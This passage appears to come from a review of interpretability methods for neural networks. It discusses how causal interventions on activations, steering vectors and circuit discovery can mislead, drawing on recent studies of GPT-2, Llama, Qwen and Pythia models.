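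Emneby and colleagues used distributed alignment search as a benchmark for their probes. For birth years in Llama, the learned direction reduced the error from 13.7 to 6.4. This direction was 26 degrees from that of the best probe with a penalty and 85 degrees from that of the probe that had no effect, which supports their recommendation to use a penalty. Nearly half of the error remained after exchanging the best single direction the search could find, so the model's use of birth years is probably more complicated than one direction.

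### Three claims about refusal

Language models refuse some harmful requests, and users try to get around these refusals with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example to show how strong a claim each kind of evidence supports.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer represents or computes refusal |
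| Setting the activations to a new value changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new jailbreaks |
| In one successful jailbreak, a certain edit would have led to a refusal | The edit would have worked in that run | The edit would work on other prompts |

Suppose that the word "explosives" in a prompt affects a layer and also causes a refusal, but not through that layer. A probe on the layer would then predict refusals as a barometer predicts storms, even though the layer doesn't cause them. Changing the layer's activations would reveal this, because the refusal rate would stay the same. If the rate did change, we would know that the layer can influence refusals, but an edit elsewhere might influence them just as much. Some circuits found through such edits also fail on new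 variants of the same task.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims, like the one in the last row, as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a specific edit. A patient who has taken one drug can't go back and take another instead, but we can run a network on the same prompt with and without the edit. If we also hold fixed any random choices in how it produces its answer, we can observe both outcomes. Claims about concepts are harder to test. To find out what the model would have done if it had recognised the request as harmful, we have to know which edit of the activations amounts to recognising harm, and we can't learn that by running the prompt again.

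### Accuracy on which inputs and interventions?

An interchange intervention accuracy is an average, so it depends on what we average over. The equality network shows how much. Suppose we exchange its first two units between many different inputs and compare the answers with the simple model's:

- If all inputs are 0 or 1, the accuracy is 100%.
- If both differences are random numbers between 0 and 1, it is about 99.5%.
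- If the first difference is a random number between 0 and 1,000 and the second is always 1, it is about 20%.

The network, the simple model and the alignment map are the same in all three cases. Every failure occurs when one difference is far larger than the other, but even the 99.5% figure doesn't show this.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) therefore defines the score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. In one experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in a layer of a digit classifier and tested whether the smaller network was a good abstraction of the original. Each test swapped the activations of some of the remaining units between two images, in both networks, and compared the networks' predictions. The networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9%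 of the time when the chance was 50%. Agreement may fall because the removed units still carry information about the first image in the original network, which matters more when more of the other units are swapped.

The score is also an estimate from a limited number of tests. By a standard bound, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tests are enough to estimate it to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 tests. The bound assumes that researchers choose the number of tests in advance. If they keep checking the result and stop when it looks good, they will tend to overstate the score.

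Asiaee's method gives intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results and whenever they stop testing. It can need far fewer tests when the results vary little. In the version with 10% exchanges, it certified an accuracy of at least 90% after 64 tests, while a simpler method with the same guarantee needed 1,141. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions they expect to fail, as long as they weight each result to correct for how often they chose that intervention. For the equality network, they might test many inputs with one very large difference, which would expose the failures quickly without distorting the average.

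Asiaee states that the method certifies the estimate but not the choice of abstraction. It could have certified the "implies" variable in BERT, because that variable's score really was close to perfect, even though the network was storing two words.

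## How interventions on activations can mislead

Overwriting part of a network's activations is a clean intervention on those activations, but it can be a bad intervention on the variable they are supposed to represent, such as which of two names came first in a sentence. The claim being tested is usually about that variable. In several known problems, the edit violates Woodward's condition M3, which allows an intervention to affect the outcome only through the variable being tested. Other problems arise even when an edit meets all his conditions.

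### States the network never reaches

An interchange intervention copies only values that the network has computed, but it combines values from two runs, and the combination may never occur in a single run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that enough exchanges of single coordinates will almost always produce such a combination. Suppose that, for one class of inputs, the activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The only exceptions are rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, and their counterparts in higher dimensions, because they contain every combination of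 the values that each coordinate can take.

Grant and colleagues also compared natural and edited activations for three common methods, including distributed alignment search. In each case, the edited activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural activations differ among themselves. This doesn't by itself discredit the methods, since the difference may not affect the output. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, and the edit adds an unnatural component v with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so v doesn't affect the output and M3 holds.

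An unnatural combination can also be harmless when later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate. Suppose this coordinate is usually about 5 when another variable is high and about 1 when that variable is low. Copying the 1 into a run where the variable is high creates a state that never occurs naturally, but the sign is still positive, so the output stays the same.

To show how an edit can do harm, Grant and colleagues constructed a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Four activations feed three units:

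- r₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- r₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- r₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the three units add up to more than 0. Inputs of class A produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is 0 for all four.

A common way to turn a B into an A is to add the difference between the two classes' average states, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) here. Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units are then 0 and the third is 0.5, so the network answers "A". The edit produces the intended answer only through the third unit, which is 0 for every natural input. If we move the edited state to the nearest point between the two natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three units are 0 and the answer goes back to "B". The edit violated M3 because it changed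 the answer through a route by which an input's class never affects it.

The side effect may stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version, the network can also answer "C", and a separate context value pushes it towards that answer. Natural states need a context value above 1.25 to produce "C". After the edit, the newly active third unit also pushes towards "C", so 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested the edit with a context value of 0.5 would see the expected "A". With a value of 1, the edited network answers "C", though the natural A states still give "A".

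Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for distributed alignment search. While learning the alignment map, they penalise the distance between each edited state and the average of natural states in which the variables have the values the edit was meant to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought edited states closer to natural ones without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. In a simulated task, a version restricted to the relevant dimensions reduced the measured gap from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Maps learned this way also worked better on classes absent from their training data.

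The penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful departures, and making a departure smaller does not necessarily make it harmless. In the network with classes A and B, a value of −0.5 in a single coordinate activated the third unit. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for telling which departures undermine a given claim. They recommend reporting departures that later layers could respond to and repeating the edit in different contexts, though nobody can test every context.

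### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe an edit that appears to locate a variable but works by activating a part of the network that is normally idle. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant. Only the third unit carries information from the input to the output.

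Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and copy in activations from a run on x = 3. Copying only h₃ changes the output from 1 to 3, as it should. Copying only h₁ or only h₂ changes nothing. We can also copy along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the diagonal between the first two units. The hidden state then becomes (2, 1, 1) and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The difference between the two runs along this direction comes from h₁, but the influence on the output comes from h₂. If we judged only by the output, we would conclude that this direction stores the input as well as h₃ does.

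Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, such as "Anna and Paul met at the café, and Paul handed a cup to", where the right answer is "Anna". Earlier research had traced how the model does this using attention heads, which move information between words. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use that signal to pick out the other name. The research also found that the MLP layer in between, which processes each position in the text separately, contributed little.

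The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for the order of the names in this MLP layer and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then copied activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log odds, and how often the model switched to the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

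| Activations copied | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

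The MLP layer turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations can't affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. Copying the entire layer even made the model slightly more confident of the right name. In the residual stream, by contrast, the effect barely depended on the disconnected part. (Every later layer uses the residual stream somehow, so there "disconnected" means only that the three most important later heads ignore it.)

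Overfitting can't easily explain the result in the MLP layer, because the test sentences had different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences. The researchers then replaced the layer's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even larger effect. Finding such a direction in the original layer is therefore weak evidence about what that layer had learned.

The same thing happened with facts in the larger GPT2-XL. An edit along one direction of an MLP layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but copying the whole layer had a negligible effect. This may explain why methods that rewrite a model's facts by changing its weights work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

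Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition can also classify intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, so the test may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

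The three-unit network supports the first objection. The natural state has the value x/√2 along the diagonal direction, and the output weights that value by √2, so this direction contributes exactly x. We can choose the other two axes so that one varies without affecting the output and the other could affect the output but never varies. In these coordinates, the diagonal is the working unit and the other two axes are the idle pair. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this example, but answer that in a real model the same redescription would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

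The result for the whole MLP layer is harder to dismiss. If the layer normally passed the order of the names to later layers, copying all of its activations should have pushed the model towards the other name. Makelov and colleagues admit that the layer might contain two signals about the order that cancel out, and that the edit might have changed only one of them. They find this implausible because they expect to find such directions in every MLP layer between two components that communicate.

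### A part that does more than the whole

In the residual stream, copying one direction had a larger effect than copying everything (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that such a result doesn't necessarily mean a method has isolated a variable cleanly, though researchers have often interpreted it that way.

Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let w describe how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. For small changes, copying along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

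e(d) = (w · d)(Δ · d)

If we divide the space into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. Copying along one direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole state only if the combined effect of the other directions would move the output the opposite way.

Suppose the two inputs differ only in the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), and the output responds equally to both coordinates, so w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state changes the output by 1, as does copying along the first coordinate, where the variable is. But copying along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes the output by 1.207, because it also moves the state 0.354 along the second coordinate, on which the two inputs don't differ. Copying along the perpendicular direction changes the output by −0.207, so the two effects sum to 1.

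If instead w = (0, 1), copying the whole state has no effect, but copying only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 0.5, which is another example of the dormant pathway. In both cases, the surplus comes from a change that switching the inputs would not have made, so the edit violates M3.

The largest effect a single direction can have is ½(w · Δ + |w||Δ|). In the three-unit network, the direction with this effect would raise the output from 1 to about 5.2, even though the source run's output is only 3.

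Whether a search picks such a direction depends on its training objective. Distributed alignment search usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, even after the edit's effect matches that of the source input. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it with several objectives in fourteen language models, on tasks from six published sources. They first intervened on the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. With cross-entropy, the learned direction exceeded this effect on almost all tasks. For film reviews in the model Qwen2.5-0.5B, its effect was three times as large. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training the search to match the effect of changing the input.

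Deeper inside the networks, copying activations along directions learned with cross-entropy had a larger effect than copying the whole state at most of the places tested, including some where copying the whole state had no significant effect. But in one version of the task with two names, even the best single direction had less effect than the whole state.

Interchange intervention accuracy can hide this problem because it records only whether the edited network gives the predicted answer. A direction that pushes the output three times too far scores the same as one that pushes it the right distance. Copying the whole state is a better reference because it requires no training, but it can also overshoot. In Pythia-410m, copying the states of two words changed the output by about 120% of the effect of replacing the entire input, because a mixture of two runs can be an unusual state.

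### Alignment maps that do the computing

All the searches so far looked for straight directions in the activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require straight directions, and a network might store a variable along a curve or in some more complicated way. But if the map between activations and variables can take any form, the map itself may perform the computation that we want to attribute to the network.

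Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit for the puzzle about two pairs of objects. It stores only whether the first pair matches (D₁) and the final answer (D₂), which it computes from all four objects in one step. It has no variable for whether the second pair matches. However, D₁ equals D₂ exactly when the second pair matches, so we can define B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂". The circuit then seems to contain both variables of the simple model, B₁ and B₂. But to set B₁ to 0 without changing B₂, we have to fix D₁ at 0 and give D₂ a new rule that compares the third and fourth objects, so the edit itself adds the comparison that the circuit lacked.

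Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can be done for practically any network. If the map is unrestricted, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
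4. The network has enough units and layers to accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions make this map possible. Because each input produces a different pattern of activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the pattern and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After an exchange, it can translate the new values into activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

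In practice, such maps could be learned in several cases. Sutter and colleagues first trained a small network on the puzzle about pairs. When they used rotations as maps, the interchange intervention accuracy for the algorithm with both B₁ and B₂ dropped substantially in the third layer, as in earlier work. With a non-linear map, a ten-layer network that can run in both directions, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the choice of map. Complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

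They then tested language models from the Pythia family on the task with two names. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names came in the same order both times. A non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task and so don't meet the fifth assumption.

Training did reduce how complex the map had to be. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced. Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance did.

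Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the conclusion that the rotations detected when the model learned the task, though they find it tempting. The rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may have been contributing something too. They face a dilemma because restricting the map may hide variables that the network uses, while lifting the restriction makes success meaningless. There is no agreed way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy.

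Woodward's conditions on an intervention don't identify this fault. They specify how to change X to test whether it affects Y, assuming we already know what X is. With an unrestricted map, we can define X after the fact so that the edits have the predicted effects.

### Whether generalisation restores the test

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They compare it to an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that simple definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to count as performing one. They also grant that, from a strictly interventionist point of view, nothing is wrong with a complicated map. It gives perfect control over the network and can be used to work out what would happen if any of the algorithm's variables changed.

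Geiger and colleagues think an artificial map may lack explanatory value. We see only a small sample of a network's behaviour, and we want to predict what it will do with new inputs or after further training. An algorithm that matches how the network actually works should help us do this, but an artificial map gives us no reason to expect that the next input will fit. Geiger and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used only linear maps to locate the variables a model used to compare prices. This helped predict whether the model would still answer correctly when the prices were in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

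They also say that even many-layered maps failed to learn the required edits in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues. This seems true only for the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, where the maps stayed at about 50%. The maps for other algorithms were nearly perfect, and Sutter and colleagues attribute the one failure to their map's limited capacity.

The proposal amounts to a new test of invariance, in which we fit a map on some inputs, keep it fixed, and check whether the relation between the edits and the output still holds on other inputs. Sutter and colleagues tried this with the two-name task. The map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names, so its domain of invariance was small.

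However, the result depends on how different the new inputs are. The same kind of map did well on new sentences with familiar names, even in models with random weights. Someone who tested only on such sentences would therefore have concluded that an untrained network implements the algorithm. No theorem specifies how wide the range of new inputs has to be, just as Woodward's account sets no fixed size for the domain of a causal relation. We can still compare maps by the range of inputs over which they hold, and run the same search on a network with random weights to see how much of the score comes from the search.

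Generalisation to new inputs isn't enough either. The learned direction in GPT-2's MLP layer kept its effect on new names, objects and templates, yet the layer as a whole didn't pass on the order of the names. An edit can reliably affect the output over a wide range of inputs through a route that the unedited network doesn't use. Invariance is still necessary if the internal variable is to explain the network's behaviour, but we also need to check how the edit reaches the output.

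### Causes that show no effect

Interventions can also miss real causes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from the philosophy of causation, where the problem is called overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. Either rock would have been enough to break it, so neither throw made a difference when judged on its own.

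Suppose a unit B in a network switches on if either of two other units is active. When both are active, silencing one has no effect on B, so a search that removes one unit at a time would discard both. Mueller recommends adding activity as well as removing it. If we start from an input that leaves both units silent and activate one, B switches on. Adding activity alone isn't enough either, because B might instead need both units. In that case, activating one while the other is silent has no effect on B, but silencing one when both are active switches B off.

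Each edit in these cases meets the conditions for an intervention, and it correctly shows that changing one unit makes no difference while the other stays active. The mistake is to conclude that the unit is never a cause. Woodward's account requires a second intervention when two effects of the same cause cancel out, and a second intervention works here too. But testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, since even 32 components have more than 4 billion subsets. Mueller suggests searching step by step instead, and using varied inputs, because two units with the same effect on one kind of text may have different effects on another.

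It is unclear how often simultaneous overdetermination occurs. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. When an output has several causes, their effects usually add up, so removing one measurably changes the output.

Researchers can overlook a cause if they measure only its effect on a model's final output, because a cause can strongly affect the next step in a chain and still have little effect on the end. Mueller describes a small language model, Pythia 70M, that continues numbered lists. Earlier work had found an internal feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that produced this feature, because the search had kept only components with a noticeable effect on the model's final prediction. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on the feature itself, and found a chain from detectors of single numbers, through detectors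 of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences.

Redundant causes don't have to act at the same time. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the score of the word the model had originally favoured. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more after the replacement, which they called the Hydra effect.

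Their simplest model of it has a component x that normally equals the input u, and an output

y = x + f

where the backup f is 0 as long as x = u, and equals u otherwise. In the intact network, x does all the work and y = u. If we set x to 0, the backup takes over and y is still u. The total effect of removing x is zero, although x was the only thing producing the output before.

The real model contained a second kind of compensation. Some late MLP layers normally reduce the score of the favoured word, and they reduced it less after an attention layer had stopped promoting that word. In the middle layers, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer had been contributing 10 points, removing it would lower the final score by only about 3. A search by removal would still detect some effect, but it would greatly underestimate the layer's normal contribution.

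One earlier explanation was that models learn to repair themselves because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, since their model repaired itself despite being trained without dropout. They conjecture that training might sometimes break components by accident and so reward robustness.

Self-repair doesn't violate M3. The later layers still compute the same functions and respond only because their inputs have changed, so their compensation is part of the removed layer's total effect. The total effect is the change in the output when we remove the layer and let the rest of the network respond. To measure the direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the output in normal operation, we have to hold all the other layers at the values they had in the intact run.

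## Whether internal mechanisms stay the same across contexts

An edit that changes a network's output on one kind of prompt may do nothing on another, as would happen in a storm forecaster with a separate pressure unit for each of ten weather stations. Researchers have tested language models for this by intervening on activations and changing the context, such as the language, question format or wording. These are background conditions in Woodward's sense, because the relation the model has to apply stays the same.

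### The same heads with different codes

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it continues with "dirty" without being told to give opposites. Earlier work traced this ability to a small number of attention heads. The sum of their outputs is called a function vector, and adding it to the model's activations on another prompt can make the model perform the task there. Researchers have therefore often treated the function vector as the model's representation of the concept itself, in this case "opposite".

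In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether this code stays the same when the format changes. They used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translations, past tenses and plurals. They presented each concept in open-ended questions in English and in another language, and in multiple-choice questions in English. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

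One ranking of every attention head used activation patching to measure the head's effect on the answer. The examples in a prompt were scrambled ("house → cold, eagle → small, clean →") so that nothing indicated the task. One head's output was then replaced with its average output on intact prompts, and the head's effect was the resulting rise in the probability of "dirty", the correct answer. A second ranking measured how consistently each head encoded a concept. A head ranked high if its outputs were similar for prompts with the same concept and dissimilar for other prompts, regardless of format.

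In all four models, the two rankings had no heads in common in their top five. Their top 100 shared only 6 heads in the larger Llama model and 13 in the larger Qwen model.

Opiełka and colleagues call the summed output of the most consistent heads a concept vector. To compare it with the function vector, they gave the larger Llama model prompts with three pairs of antonyms, then two English words with their French translations, then a new word such as "salty". Without intervention, the model gave a 49% probability to the beginning of the French "salé" and 2% to "sweet". They then added an antonym vector from one of the three formats. The table shows which continuation gained the most probability and by how many percentage points.

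| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended French | "su", as in "sucré" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

Multiple-choice answers such as "(d)" begin with a bracket, so the function vector had evidently encoded the format as well as the concept. Concept vectors were more consistent across formats, though function vectors usually had a larger effect when the formats matched. In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors from English prompts made the model produce Spanish antonyms, so they seem to encode "opposite" rather than "English opposite".

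However, concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the concept, and patching the heads they come from didn't restore a scrambled task. They can strengthen a concept already in the prompt but apparently can't introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads might detect the concept and pass it to the heads that produce the answer, or might serve as a backup. Patching one head at a time could miss either role, because other heads could still do the same job.

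Patching within a single format might have favoured heads tied to that format. To check this, Opiełka and colleagues copied head outputs from prompts in one format into scrambled prompts in another. In the larger Llama model, this identified between one and four of the original top five function heads in each of the six format combinations, and none of the top five concept heads. The components that drive the task are therefore fairly stable across formats, even though the way they encode it changes.

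The effects were very uneven, though. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.41 when its output was moved from a French prompt into an English one, but by only 0.02 from open-ended English into multiple choice. The increase was 0.23 in the opposite direction, which is surprising because function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles in these two formats. The multiple-choice code must still contain something the model can use in open-ended questions. The steering experiment may have hidden this by adding the vector at ten times its normal size, which would also amplify the part that produces brackets.

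In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, "invariance" means that a code looks similar in every format, whereas Woodward's invariance is a property of the relation between a variable and its effect. A head could encode "opposite" differently in each format and still make the model produce opposites in all of them, provided that later layers decode each code correctly. The relation would be invariant, but we could detect this only with an alignment map that accounts for the format. Such a map is more complex, and with a complex enough map we could find a variable in almost any network.

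### Steering vectors and the prompts they fail on

A steering vector is any fixed vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Function and concept vectors are examples, and researchers have also made steering vectors for general tendencies, such as agreeing with the user.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the effects of steering vectors varied widely from one input to another. According to a later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat, and on a significant portion of inputs the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. A vector can have a positive average effect despite these reversals. For example, if it shifts a behaviour by +1 on 70% of inputs and by −1 on the rest, its average effect is +0.4.

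Part of the variation came from the models' bias toward certain answers, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No", even though the training examples were balanced. As with the opening bracket, the form of the answer interfered with an edit meant to affect its content.

Many steering vectors kept working when the prompts changed, but for several concepts they failed after a reasonable change of wording. Vectors transferred best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering, which resembles the concept vectors' dependence on examples in the prompt. The strength of the effects depended more on the behaviour than on which of the two models was steered. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how reliably one could steer a current model.

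### Circuits for variants of one task

A circuit is a set of components and connections that is enough for a network to perform a task. To find one, researchers estimate how much each connection matters, either by patching or by a faster approximation that uses gradients, and keep the most important few percent. They then overwrite what passes along all the other connections with activations from an altered prompt. If m measures how strongly the network prefers the right answer to a wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

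f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every connection is overwritten. A circuit that works as well as the whole network scores 1.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. They made 32 variants of four tasks by, for example, changing the number of people in a sentence or making active verbs passive. For each variant, they found a circuit with 5% of the network's connections and tested it on related variants. A transfer failed if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than noise in the test prompts could explain. The table combines the results for GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

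| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two or more names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Saying which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. But 101 of the pairs come from the task with boxes, so this result mostly reflects that task. Circuits for repeated sequences transferred every time.

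One of the largest failures occurred in Qwen, on prompts that list objects and boxes and then ask about one of them. The circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer and the overlap between circuits both declined gradually as the positions moved further apart. Overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all the connections in either circuit, fell from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. A gradual decline points more to several mechanisms whose contributions shift with position than to a sudden switch between two. Rai and colleagues cite earlier work that found three interacting mechanisms in this task.

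High faithfulness doesn't show that there is only one mechanism, either. In Llama, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the boxes task, and the circuit for boxes had 0.12 on addition. Rai and colleagues then searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for the separate circuits on their own tasks. But the search had mostly combined the two circuits: 28% of the new circuit's connections belonged to both, 15% only to the one for addition and 55% only to the one for boxes. Similarly, if a network had a separate pressure unit for each of ten weather stations, a circuit that included all ten units would be faithful at every station.

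One proposed remedy is to group prompts by the connections that matter for each one before searching for circuits. For the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, this grouping mostly separated the variants, and in four cases it produced circuits that clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than random grouping.

### What a failed transfer shows

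If a circuit fails on a new variant of the task, the network may be using a different mechanism there. But the network might also have just one mechanism that works only on a narrow range of inputs, or the search for the circuit might have found only part of a mechanism that works in both cases.

We can check whether the mechanism has a narrow domain by testing the whole network on the new variant. If the network also answers incorrectly, its mechanism may have stopped working. If it still answers correctly, something outside the circuit must be contributing, either a different mechanism or a part of the original one that the search missed. Rai and colleagues used only tasks that each model performed with reasonable accuracy, so the second case is probably more common in their results.

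Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show how easily a search for circuits can suggest differences that aren't there. They used a copying task in which a model sees a random sequence of words such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, plus a mixture. The copying rule is the same in every case, so there is no obvious need for separate mechanisms. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

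The circuits for different bands looked different. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words gave the right answer on 92.1% of prompts with commoner words, but circuits for commoner words managed only 71.7% on rarer ones. This resembles the one-way transfers in the previous table. However, several further tests indicated a single mechanism:

- In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an overlap of only 0.39, hardly more than circuits from different bands (0.37). Most of the difference therefore arose from repeating the search.
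- Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit helped with other bands almost as much as with their own (97% as much in the largest model and 81% in the smallest).
- In the four larger models, interchange interventions between prompts from different bands had an accuracy of at least 94%, practically the same as within a band.

The transfer apparently worked in only one direction because the circuits differed in size. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for more common words. The search on more common words had discarded connections that were necessary for rarer words.

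When two routes through a network can do the same job, a search that removes one connection at a time chooses between them arbitrarily. It might remove one route in one run and the other in the next, which would give two different circuits for the same behavior.

To check whether these tests can detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised pair after another. In six of the ten, disabling components confirmed that the two rules depended on different parts of the network. In these six, circuits transferred almost perfectly between samples with the same cue, but connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small networks where the mechanisms are cleanly separated.

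This makes the 86 one-way transfers weak evidence of different mechanisms. The 7 pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence, because a smaller circuit contained in a larger one would still transfer in one direction. An interchange intervention between variants would test this more directly. If we can copy a variable's value from one variant into another and get the predicted answer, the two variants share that variable, even if their circuits look different.

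The circuit found can depend more on the search method than on the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two ways of scoring components on six tasks and five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Whether a model appears to reuse its mechanism across examples also depends on the size of the components we count. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP layers, the components that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 89% of an example's circuit. When the circuits consisted of individual MLP neurons, the figure was about 4%. But the larger components were not specific to the task. With one of the scoring methods, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points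 more than disabling another task's circuit. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks.

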